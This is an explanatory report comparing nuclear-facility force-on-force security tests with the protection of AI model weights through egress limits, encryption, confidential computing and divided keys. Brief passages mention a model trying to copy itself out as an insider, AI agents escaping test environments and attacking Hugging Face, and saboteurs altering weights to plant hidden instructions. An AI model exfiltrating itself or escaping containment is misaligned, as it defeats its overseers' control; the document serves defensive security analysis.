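| Attackers finish | 2 | Failure | Failure |
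| Overall score | 10 | 50% | 80% |

Any set of exercises will score at least as well under denial of task as under denial of access, because attackers who never reach the target can't finish their task there. The higher score therefore doesn't show that denial of task is the better strategy. In a fair comparison, the guards would also follow a different plan for each strategy.

A score can also leave out important harm. POGO's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, a 2001 investigation, describes exercises at Rocky Flats, a nuclear plant near Denver, in which an emergency alarm sent everyone out of the building and the guards shot indiscriminately at the people coming out. They "killed" all the attackers, but also all the employees and several other guards. According to POGO, the guard force counted these exercises as successes.

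### Livermore, April 2008

The best-documented failure took place at Livermore during an inspection by the department's independent oversight office. Zagorin reported that the attackers quickly overpowered the defences and reached a mock payload of nuclear material. NNSA's official statement, *Security Inspection of Livermore Lab Completed* (2008), announced security upgrades but didn't disclose who had won. Mason's *Livermore lab fails terror test* (2008) reported that an unnamed department official then confirmed that the attackers had reached their objective.

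It is less clear what the attackers did next. POGO's *Transforming the U.S. Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex* (2009) claims that they succeeded in two scenarios, stealing material in one and detonating an improvised device on the spot in the other. It cites Zagorin's TIME article, which mentions theft and device-building only as usual options in such exercises. POGO's *Livermore Mock Terrorists Exercise Ends in Debacle* (2008), written soon after the test, says only that the attackers gained access to the material. POGO may have had other sources, but the one it cited does not support the 2009 claim.

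GAO, which audited Livermore after the exercise, reported that the laboratory had to carry out denial of task, so the guards did not fail merely because the attackers reached the material. The inspectors still gave the guards the lowest possible rating. This suggests that more went wrong, but the inspectors based the rating on 13 findings that included individual skills and equipment. Public evidence confirms that the attackers reached the material, but not that they completed a theft or built a device.

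Officials said the attackers had unrealistic advantages. They had toured the site beforehand and knew where the defenders would be. They started at the Superblock's fence, well inside the laboratory's grounds, and some started in rooms inside the buildings, as if they had already fought their way in. Starting there leaves guards almost no chance to deny access but can still give them time to deny the task, so the exercise tested denial of task, which was Livermore's strategy, better than it tested denial of access.

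The attackers' head start also doesn't explain many of the problems that GAO described. Guards failed to go to their assigned fighting positions, and poor communication slowed their response. They had done well in individual qualification tests but could not fight effectively as a team. They faced the 2003 version of the threat. The department had excused Livermore from preparing for the larger force in the 2005 version because it planned to remove the material.

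A truck-mounted machine gun that was central to the defence plan also failed. The laboratory had tested how quickly officers could reach the gun and position it, but not how well it would work in different attacks. Safety and security concerns prevented officers from testing its operation at the Superblock, and environmental concerns kept them from training with it at a nearby range. The laboratory nevertheless reported that it had completed all required tests of the gun and other essential equipment. About six months before the exercise, NNSA's local office had given the laboratory's security the highest possible rating.

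The controllers made mistakes too. They failed to pass on information about simulated explosions, which might have changed the outcome. The inspectors and laboratory officials blamed a lack of practice. Livermore had missed its required annual exercise in 2007.

NNSA later cut the contractor's fee by $16 million, partly because of the exercise, according to POGO's *Livermore Lab Has to Pay for Safety and Security Problems*. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the laboratory added guards and moved some material to more secure storage. The laboratory then ran four full exercises in August and November 2008, and GAO recorded that the guards succeeded in all of them. The guards also quickly repelled the mock attackers in the next annual exercise, in April 2009, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *U.S. Department of Energy review shows strengthened security posture* (2009).

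Five wins in a row are encouraging but don't prove that the guards had become highly reliable. Guards who win only 55 percent of their exercises would still win five in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵).

### Y-12, Los Alamos and other sites

The evidence for other failures is weaker. POGO wrote in 2009 that mock attackers at Y-12 had removed simulated nuclear material from the site in a 2007 exercise, but it named no source. If the claim is true, the guards failed under all three strategies, including containment.

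POGO's undated article *Oak Ridge Y-12 Facility Fails to Protect Nuclear Materials During Mock Test* is about a different exercise. Y-12 was supposed to keep attackers out of the areas that held its uranium. Unnamed witnesses called the results of the exercise "pretty ugly", but POGO did not report whether the attackers got in.

The 2001 investigation relied largely on anonymous insiders, including special forces soldiers who had played attackers. One of its named contributors was Ronald Timm, the security analyst whose company made foam-filled doors. It reported two successful thefts:

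- At Los Alamos, an Army team took enough weapons-grade uranium for numerous weapons and wheeled it away in a garden cart. The department argued that the test was unfair.
- At Rocky Flats, Navy SEALs took enough plutonium for several bombs. The guards discovered them only as they were leaving.

POGO also reported that guards protecting nuclear convoys lost six of seven exercises in December 1998 because they had too few people, inadequate weapons and poor tactics. Few results from convoy exercises are public, but seven exercises in one month probably tested much the same tactics, so they provide less evidence than seven spread over several years.

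POGO considered the mostly underground Device Assembly Facility at the Nevada Test Site the most secure site in the weapons complex, but it gave no test result for the facility.

*Nuke Labs Flop Security Tests* (2003) quotes Rich Levernier, who ran mock attacks for the government for six years. He said that his teams had captured plutonium at Los Alamos and escaped in more than half of their tests, sometimes without meeting a guard. Levernier knew the exercises first-hand, but OODA Loop noted that he was also pursuing a lawsuit when he went public. POGO had earlier quoted unnamed experts who had conducted the tests and who put the failure rate across the department's sites at more than 50 percent. Levernier may have been one of them, so the two claims may not be independent.

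Representative Edward Markey said that Navy SEALs had reached nuclear material in exercises and assembled a device. The University of California, which then ran both Livermore and Los Alamos, denied that the laboratories had such deficiencies. Its spokesman told the Daily Bruin (2002) that professional guards who were "constantly trained and tested" defended the laboratories well. This general assurance did not address what had happened in any particular exercise.

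If all these accounts are accurate, the guards failed to deny access in every case where the attackers reached material, and in the thefts they also failed to deny the task. But insiders are more likely to leak embarrassing failures than routine successes, so we can't tell from the public cases how often either strategy fails.

### How realistic are the exercises?

For a 2005 audit, GAO interviewed 105 randomly selected guards at five sites outside NNSA. Of the 84 who had taken part in a force-on-force exercise, 23 considered the exercises realistic, 23 somewhat realistic and 38 not realistic.

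Some unrealistic conditions make the guards' job harder. Thirty-three of the 84 said safety considerations interfered with realism. Some were not allowed to run up stairs, climb fences or drive above the speed limit. Livermore's director told Congress that guards there could not use smoke or climb ladders to the Superblock's roof, according to Physics Today's *DOE officials detail security concerns at labs* (2008).

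Other conditions help the guards. Zagorin reported that guards always know an exercise is coming, which removes the attackers' advantage of surprise. Exercises usually take place at night or on weekends, when guards don't have to deal with hostages or avoid shooting employees. In the timing model for vaults, a warning shortens the response time, R, and a speed limit lengthens it, but nobody can tell from a final score which effect was larger.

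An exercise may also reveal little about guards who didn't take part. A 2004 department review found that the average guard took part in one only every four to six years. More exercises would help, but the Secretary had ordered more frequent testing in 2001, and the sites had found the order too burdensome.

### A model of a fuel-processing plant

Computer models can repeat an attack many times without tiring anyone or closing a building. *Physical Security Model Development of an Electrochemical Facility* (Cipiti, Parks and colleagues, 2020) describes a Sandia study of a hypothetical plant that reprocesses used reactor fuel. Its main purpose was to help designers plan security before construction, when changes are cheaper.

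The plant stores its separated uranium and plutonium-bearing product in a hardened basement vault. Ten guards are on site, and two local police officers arrive after 10 minutes. The team modelled attacks by four to eight people who were as well trained as the guards and willing to die. One program calculated the probability that the guards would arrive in time, and another estimated the probability that they would win by simulating the fight repeatedly with random variations. The team multiplied the two probabilities, as in NNSA's formula.

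The guards used only containment. The basic design prevented theft at least 75 percent of the time against six or fewer outside attackers. A site would need 18 guards against six attackers under the usual rule of three guards for every attacker.

The design did much worse against sabotage, and against thieves with an insider who had hidden material in a more convenient place. In every scenario, the guards had a 99 percent chance of arriving before the attackers finished, so the scenarios differed in how likely the guards were to win the fight. Cipiti and colleagues explained that breaking into the vault took long enough for guards to set up positions around the building. Delay at a target can therefore help guards win even when they would have arrived in time without it.

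This is not a clean test of the vault, because the insider scenario also changed the attackers' route and other details. The vault's delay was part of the basic design, and the three upgrade packages did not add to it:

1. The first added double-door entry chambers, known as mantraps, and changed the guards' response.
2. The second also moved outdoor patrols inside.
3. The third added earlier detection, landscaping that slows people on foot, and protected fighting positions.

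The first two packages were cheap and brought major improvements. With the third, the system succeeded at least 90 percent of the time in every scenario, even against eight attackers.

These percentages depend on the assumption that alarms and barriers work as designed and guards follow the plan. At Livermore, the gun failed and guards did not go to their positions. Analysts can also make a defence look better by giving the attackers too little equipment. POGO quoted the department's own oversight office, which complained that planners customarily left out readily available weapons, which could inflate the guards' calculated effectiveness.

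### The chance and choice of attack

Even a perfect model of this kind would calculate only how likely guards are to stop a particular attack, not how likely anyone is to attempt it. Congress had NNSA ask the National Academies whether more quantitative methods could improve NNSA's security decisions. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) concluded that calculating risk more precisely was not the solution. It found "no comprehensive analytical basis" for defining the strategies a creative attacker might use, or for assigning probabilities to them.

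This affects the choice between strategies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one defence plan stops 90 percent of thefts and 60 percent of sabotage attacks, while another stops 80 percent and 75 percent. If the two kinds of attack do equal harm, the first plan is better only if more than 60 percent of attacks are thefts. According to the committee, planners have no sound way to estimate that share.

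The committee still recommended some analysis, in the form of a "total systems approach" in which NNSA would study how its security measures depend on one another. It also recommended joint exercises with the outside organizations that would help respond to an attack. It questioned whether the scenarios NNSA used to design and test its defences covered enough possible attacks, which matters because a site can keep passing the same test and still be vulnerable to an attack that hasn't been tested.

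### Comparing the two strategies

No public evidence directly compares denial of access with denial of task. The known exercises involved different sites, attackers and rules, and the Sandia model used containment.

Exercises alone would probably never show which strategy stops more attacks. Suppose one strategy stops 85 percent of attacks and the other 70 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the department would need about 118 exercises with each strategy. A single site running one exercise a year would need more than two centuries to complete them.

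A simulation could make the comparison much faster. Analysts could keep the building, the attackers and the number of guards the same, and change only the guards' plan and deadline. They would still have to assume how long the attackers need at the target, and a different assumption could reverse the result.

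## What must a thief of AI model weights complete, and when is the loss final?

Nuclear sites keep secret how long attackers would need at the target. For AI model weights, anyone can calculate part of that time, because a thief working over a network must send a very large file through a connection of limited speed.

Some developers publish their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the weights of their main models secret and run the models for customers, so they can watch for misuse and refuse requests. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once people can run a model themselves. A thief with a readable copy of the weights could also run the model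 without those safeguards.

Most work on preventing this theft starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND that draws on interviews with 32 security and AI experts. It lists 38 kinds of attack, ranging from password guessing and bribery to an armed break-in. It also explains that weights attract thieves because stealing them avoids the expense of training. Training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words.

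### The steps of a theft

A thief has to complete up to five steps.

| Step | What the thief has afterwards | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a computer that holds the weights | A foothold in the network | Shut the thief out |
| Copy the weights | A second copy, still inside the network | Delete the copy or cut the connection |
| Move the copy out | A file on a computer the thief controls | Protect the key, if the file is encrypted |
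| Make it readable | Plaintext weights | Very little |
| Run it | A working model | Very little |

A copy still inside the developer's network does no harm if staff find and delete it. The loss usually becomes final at the end of the third step, when a usable copy has left the network. If the copy is encrypted and the thief has no key, the loss becomes final at the fourth step.

The fifth step gives the developer little protection. According to RAND, the thief needs only enough computing power and the model's architecture (its structure before training), and might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. A government or a large company would probably already have the computers. Readable weights need no processing comparable to the months of chemistry that thieves of diluted plutonium may face.

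The third step also has to be nearly complete before it does much harm. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. A developer who cuts the connection after 90 percent of the file has gone may therefore have prevented most of the harm. But the thief keeps that 90 percent, and needs only the remaining 10 percent if he gets back in before the developer replaces the model.

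### Access, task and containment

For weights, denial of access means the thief never reaches a computer that holds them. Denial of task means the thief may reach one but never gets a usable copy out. Containment, the nuclear strategy of keeping thieves and material inside the facility, is almost the same as denial of task here, because the thief's task is to get the copy out.

Denial of access is harder for weights than for metal in a vault. Metal can stay locked up for years, but a model is useful only while it runs, so its weights sit in the memory of many machines, some of which answer requests from the internet. Developers can at least keep copies in fewer places. *Security*, a 2025 talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops.

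Developers can also reduce the number of people with access, though the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to go. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's way of easing the conflict resembles denial of task. Most people who work with the weights don't need to read them out in full, so they can use software that lets them run the model but makes the weights hard to copy.

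### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

An inventory will eventually reveal that stolen metal is missing. Copying leaves the original weights in place, so a check of the developer's files shows nothing missing. The developer has to detect the copying or the transfer from access records and network traffic, and a thief who goes undetected in both may never be found out. RAND notes that most skilled groups that break into networks and stay there, such as state hackers, go undiscovered for years.

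Recapturing stolen weights is almost useless, because the thief can copy them within minutes and police who seize a drive can't know whether it holds the only copy. Guards who retake a stolen container of nuclear material, by contrast, have recovered the metal. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time "irreversibly leaked". It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

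A thief of weights can also work from another country, out of reach of any guard, and try again after a failure. The thief may even be the AI model itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider.

These differences change what delay is for. In the timing model for vaults, timing starts at the alarm, and delay gives the guards time to arrive and stop the thief. If no alarm sounds, the guards' response time makes no difference. Delaying a transfer then helps only by giving the developer more chances to notice it or by lasting until the model is no longer worth stealing.

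Unlike plutonium, model weights can become outdated. For this reason, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) divides thefts by speed. The fastest are over before anyone can intervene. A theft that takes days or weeks gives the developer's staff a chance to stop it, and one that takes months or years may yield an outdated model. Obsolescence protects better against a commercial rival than against someone who wants a dangerous capability, because a model that can help build a weapon can still do so after newer ones appear.

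### Limits on outgoing data

A large file delays thieves who have only a slow connection, much as a heavy container delays thieves who can't carry it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says that weights take up terabytes, which makes them "impossible to memorize or verbally transmit" and harder to take out unnoticed. A developer can lengthen the delay by limiting how fast data may leave the computers that hold the weights.

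Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, and each takes one byte. The file is then 8 × 10¹² bits, and the transfer time is its size divided by the connection speed. If the developer has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, a thief whose transfer takes T days finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues use the same formula. The last column below assumes an invented 5 percent chance of detection per day.

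| Outgoing speed | Transfer time | Chance that the thief finishes undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | Over 99.9% |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 95% |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 62% |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 0.9% |

Anthropic adopted a version of this defence in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter security. Its more than 100 security controls included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the places that hold the weights and can block unusual traffic. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become so low that a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of its systems. Setting the limits also forced the company to learn how data was leaving its networks, which helped it detect and respond to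 attacks.

That design combines delay with detection, much as a vault does. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further, with a hardware-enforced cap meant to hold "even if attempts go undetected". The cap would apply to everything leaving a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside one building that contains the computers with direct access to the weights. The developer would set the cap so low that the theft would take longer than the thief would accept.

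A hard cap also restricts legitimate use. For copying out the example model to take three years, the cap would have to be about 85 kilobits a second, or roughly 300,000 pages of plain text a day. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text-only service receives 10 pages a day, so the cap would serve about 30,000 people. That would easily cover a developer's own researchers but is far too few for a public service with millions of customers.

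This may partly explain why the experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the model is much larger than its necessary outputs, which is more plausible for internal research, the use they mainly have in mind. They suggest doing data-heavy work inside the enclave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from answers before sending them out.

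A public service needs to let much more data through, so Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the data instead. A separate, isolated server tests whether the model would have produced the outgoing answers. They estimate that their method would make a hidden theft take more than 200 days instead of about one, for a one-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day. They tested it on open models with up to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the model in that estimate.

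### Ways around the weight of the file

A thief can shorten the theft by compressing the file. Brown and colleagues found that attackers willing to repair the model afterwards could compress it 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, though most of their tests used small models. Those ratios are for models stored at two bytes per parameter. The example model is stored at one byte, so it would shrink 8 to 50 times. At 10 megabits a second, the theft would then take between 4 and 28 hours instead of 9 days. To keep the three-year delay, the developer would have to lower the cap by the same factor, and could then serve only about 600 to 3,800 people.

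Using several channels at once has a similar effect. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each send out a ten-thousandth of the weights. At 10 megabits a second per server, the thief would have the whole example model in 80 seconds. A limit therefore has to cover all the servers together. The same problem arises if a developer splits the model across five enclaves with separate caps, because a thief who had broken into all five could take a fifth from each. Roll-up is the equivalent problem at nuclear sites.

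A network limit may keep a remote thief from moving the weights, but the simplest way around it is for an employee to carry them out on a pocket-sized storage drive. Brown and colleagues leave this case out of their analysis. A developer has to prevent it with physical security like that used at nuclear sites. RAND would ban devices near the weights at its higher security levels, and Thiergart and colleagues call for double-door entrances and a rule that two people be present.

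Their draft also requires any transfer too large for the cap to go on encrypted drives, so some drives would leave the building legitimately. Guards would have to tell authorized drives from stolen ones, and couriers would have to protect the authorized drives on the road.

Limits on the amount of outgoing data do not protect small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of the methods behind an advanced model can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. A cap on outgoing data would not stop someone from recording conversations this way.

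### Altering weights instead of stealing them

A saboteur may want to change the weights, for example so that the model fails at certain tasks or obeys a hidden instruction. This requires access to the weights but no large outgoing transfer, so a limit on outgoing data barely slows the saboteur. If the change is small, the dwell time may be seconds.

However, the loss may not become final until after the attack. An altered model does little harm until someone uses it or trains another model with it. Until then, the developer can compare the weights with a trusted copy and restore them. Restoring them later doesn't undo what the altered model has already done, such as writing faulty code that engineers have added to other systems.

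Spare copies therefore protect against sabotage but increase the risk of theft, since each one is another target. Checking the weights for tampering is also harder during training, when they are supposed to change constantly and the developer has no finished version to compare them with. A saboteur could also tamper with the training data instead of the weights, and Thiergart and colleagues say the best available defences against this are still insufficient.

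RAND limited its 2024 study to theft, but later proposals are broader. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national programme against theft, malicious modification and sabotage.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each security level by the attackers a system should be able to stop, much as a nuclear site plans its defences around the design basis threat. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

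| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of measures to protect weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and records of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, with monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
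| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models in public use |

The descriptions of attackers are public, unlike those in the Department of Energy's classified document. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. But a developer can't determine from the descriptions which level it needs. RAND leaves that decision to others. Its experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

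In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". By August 2026 its position had changed, at least for facilities that run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could build such facilities to SL5 using proven technology. They would have one-way data links, fixed software and very limited outside connections, so RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response rather than general service. It also recommends detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that the evidence so far is an engineering argument rather than a tested building.

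Thiergart and colleagues, a non-profit task force advised by staff at several AI companies, wrote a standard meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Developers would do the slow work early, such as putting up buildings and persuading chipmakers to add security features, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft leaves open whether companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. It also does not allow direct network connections between enclaves, so it is unclear whether developers could still train one model across several distant sites.

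### Developers and standards bodies in 2026

Anthropic's 2025 controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, and its firm commitment remains at about that level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy the company adopted in February 2026, says that Anthropic promises at least these protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic puts more ambitious plans in a public list of goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which includes preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched the "moonshot" research projects on that list, but launching them provides much less assurance than a working barrier would.

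After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said in August that it was raising security standards wherever it trains and tests models, at "great cost" and with delays to its research. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its main safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). These measures largely respond to models getting out of their test environments. They may also hinder a human thief, but OpenAI does not describe a limit on outgoing data like Anthropic's.

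The Indian Express, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that some OpenAI employees had warned the company's leaders and board about lax security. The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. The company replied that it invests heavily in security against insiders, criminals and states. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security in August.

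The US government has begun work on a common standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a draft analysis of threats to AI data centres, with basic recommendations (the law firm Wiley, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, 2026). The agenda for a NIST workshop in July (NIST, 2026) included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for data-centre security. NIST's recommendations are not binding, so each developer still chooses which attackers to prepare for unless a regulator or customer requires a particular level.

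## Do encryption and divided keys stop a thief from using stolen weights?

A thief who carries the weights out on a drive gets past any limit on outgoing data. But if the file is encrypted, he can't read it without the key, the secret number that reverses the encryption. Encryption protects weights much as a coded lock protects a captured nuclear weapon. The developer can worry less about each copy of the file, but has to guard the key and every place where the weights are readable.

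### Storage, transit and use

Developers can encrypt weights in storage (on drives and in cloud accounts) and in transit (between machines), but neither measure protects the weights while the model runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that running a model requires full access to its weights, because methods of calculating directly with encrypted numbers are still too slow for large models. Encryption "in use" therefore means that the weights become plaintext only inside hardware that keeps out other programs and the machine's operator.

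A thief who has only the encrypted file can try to guess the key. A 128-bit key, a common length, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At a billion billion guesses a second, he would need about 5 trillion years on average to find the right one. A weapon's code can be much shorter because the lock stops accepting guesses after a few errors, while nothing limits the number of guesses at a stolen file.

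Diluting plutonium delays thieves because they must purify it chemically before using it, though a skilled group can do this faster. Decrypting stolen weights depends much more on having the key than on skill. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that one processor core can encrypt or decrypt at most about 14 gigabytes a second. At that speed, a thief with the key could decrypt a one-terabyte model in a little over a minute.

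The thief can also steal the encrypted file now and decrypt it later. He might get the key in a future break-in, or advances in mathematics or quantum computing might eventually break the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Even if the developer encrypts the model again with a new key, the old key still opens the stolen copy. The thief may therefore gain usable weights years after the theft, although the model may be outdated by then.

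Limits on outgoing data do little to protect the key. A thief could send out a 256-bit key in 3 milliseconds, even under the earlier example's cap of 85 kilobits a second.

### How the key reaches the processor

Confidential computing is the usual way to give a running model its key without showing it to the people who operate the machine. It relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose memory even the operating system can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that works roughly as follows:

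1. Staff encrypt the finished weights and put the file in ordinary storage. A separate key service holds the key.
2. A server starts an enclave containing a small program that loads and runs models. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program, which changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The server copies the encrypted weights into the enclave.
4. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can open it.
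5. The hardware signs a statement that contains the fingerprint and the public key. This is the attestation.
6. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs. If both checks succeed, it encrypts the weights' key with the public key and sends it back.
7. The enclave opens the message, decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI processor, which runs the model.

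A thief who copies the server's drive gets only encrypted weights, and one who intercepts the reply in step 6 can't decrypt it. If he replaces the loading program with his own, the fingerprint no longer matches and the key service rejects the request. To get readable weights, he has to break into the enclave, get the key service to release the key improperly, or find an unencrypted copy elsewhere.

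### Where the weights are still readable

Even if every step works, plaintext can exist in several places.

| Place | Why the weights are readable there |
|---|---|
| Training and final adjustments | Staff and software are still changing the weights, often outside an enclave |
| Leftover copies and backups | Someone saved them before encryption and never destroyed them |
| The enclave on the main processor | The loading program decrypts them |
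| The link to the AI processor | Some AI processors can't receive encrypted data |
| The AI processor | It needs the numbers to run the model |

Memory encryption doesn't change the last row of the table. Intel's processors encrypt data on its way to the memory chips, but data inside the processor stays in plaintext (Intel, 2026).

In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), Anthropic said it was working on a small trusted loader program, isolated from the rest of the server, that could read the weights while the larger and frequently changing part of the software could not. But the technology for sharing encrypted memory with AI processors was not yet well established, so Anthropic would continue to rely on its computing providers for physical security and for the software that separates programs on a shared machine. The design would therefore protect the weights from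 much of Anthropic's own software before it could protect them from a dishonest provider.

Anthropic called this early research. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for the same purpose, criticizes the white paper as a high-level overview with no implementation that others could deploy. But the basic technique is already in commercial use. According to the *Confidential Computing Primer* from the AI company Cohere, the company's Model Vault Encrypted service runs models inside this kind of protected environment and uses an Intel service to check attestations. This is evidence that the steps work in normal operation, but not that they resist a capable thief.

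### Who controls the key service

With this design, security depends on who can make the key service release the key, rather than on who holds it. The most convenient choice is a key service run by the cloud company that also hosts the model. But a thief who took over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights, add himself to the release policy and decrypt them without attacking the enclave.

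A developer can instead run the key service on its own machine, but then it has to build the service securely and check attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a challenging engineering task. It can also put the service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, as effectively requiring this setup. It is hard to build on some current systems because an enclave may have no permanent storage to keep a key through a restart.

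If engineers replace a flawed loading program but forget to remove the old version from the approved list, a thief can also get the key by running that version. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. The service should also record each decryption so staff can investigate unexpected ones.

### Dividing the key

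A developer can reduce its dependence on any one key holder by dividing the key with threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979. If the developer simply cut the key into five pieces, each piece would reveal part of the key, and losing one would make the rest useless. Threshold secret sharing avoids both problems.

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks two random numbers, say 2 and 1, and uses them to draw a curve:

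y = 7 + 2x + x²

Each holder gets one point on the curve: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) or (5, 42). Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three holders can calculate its height at x = 0, which is the secret. The first three, for example, would calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Many curves pass through any two of the points, so two holders can't tell which is right. Real systems use very large numbers and a special form of arithmetic, so that two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

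Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has a 10 percent chance of compromising each holder, independently of the others. With one holder, the key falls in 10 percent of cases. With three shares needed out of five, the thief has to compromise at least three holders:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

The developer also needs the key to be available. If each holder is absent 5 percent of the time, a key with a single holder is unavailable 5 percent of the time. If any three of five holders can unlock it, the key is unavailable only when at least three are absent, which happens about 0.1 percent of the time. The three-of-five rule therefore protects better against theft than a single holder does and also makes the key available more often. Requiring more of the five holders would improve protection but reduce availability, and requiring fewer would do the reverse.

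| Shares needed | Thief gets the key | Key unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

These figures depend heavily on the holders' risks being independent. All five holders might keep their shares with the same cloud company, use the same type of device or obey the same manager. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that one fault exposes every share at once, while each holder's overall risk stays at 10 percent. A thief then gets the key in about 2.5 percent of cases, nearly three times as often as with independent risks. Adding more holders with the same weakness can't bring the risk below 2 percent.

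In the simplest arrangement, one machine collects three shares and reconstructs the key, so a thief who controls that machine doesn't need to compromise any of the holders. If the machine has a 5 percent chance of compromise, independent of the holders, the total risk rises from 0.9 percent to about 5.8 percent. Some methods use the shares to decrypt data without reconstructing the key, but the weights still become plaintext in the machine that runs the model.

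It is safer to reconstruct the key inside the enclave. Each holder would release its share only if the enclave's attestation passed that holder's check, so one corrupt administrator could not release the key alone. Anthropic said it was exploring a related idea, in which outside parties would validate the trusted code and run independent key servers. But if all the holders rely on the same chipmaker's signature, a thief who can forge it can deceive them all.

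### The cost of running models this way

If encrypting weights during use made models much slower, few developers would adopt it. Published measurements of the slowdown differ, partly because the researchers used different chips, software and workloads.

| Source | Nvidia AI processor | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | H100 | 4–8% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100 | 11.5–20.2% when handling many requests at once |
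| Asad and Grunseid | B200, a newer chip | About 1–3% with well-configured software, 30–40% with some standard settings |

Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that the slowdown shrank as the chip processed more requests together and as inputs grew longer. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the larger of two models reached its capacity limit earlier in protected mode. A developer that loses 20 percent of its speed needs 25 percent more machines to serve the same customers, so the difference between the low and high figures can mean a lot of money.

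Asad and Grunseid attribute much of the variation to how the server sends instructions to the chip. Encryption barely slows the chip's calculations, but it slows communication, adding about 12 microseconds to each instruction. In a simulated step of text generation, the protected system took 2.4 times as long as the unprotected one when the instructions were sent one at a time, but only 4 percent longer when they were sent as a single bundle.

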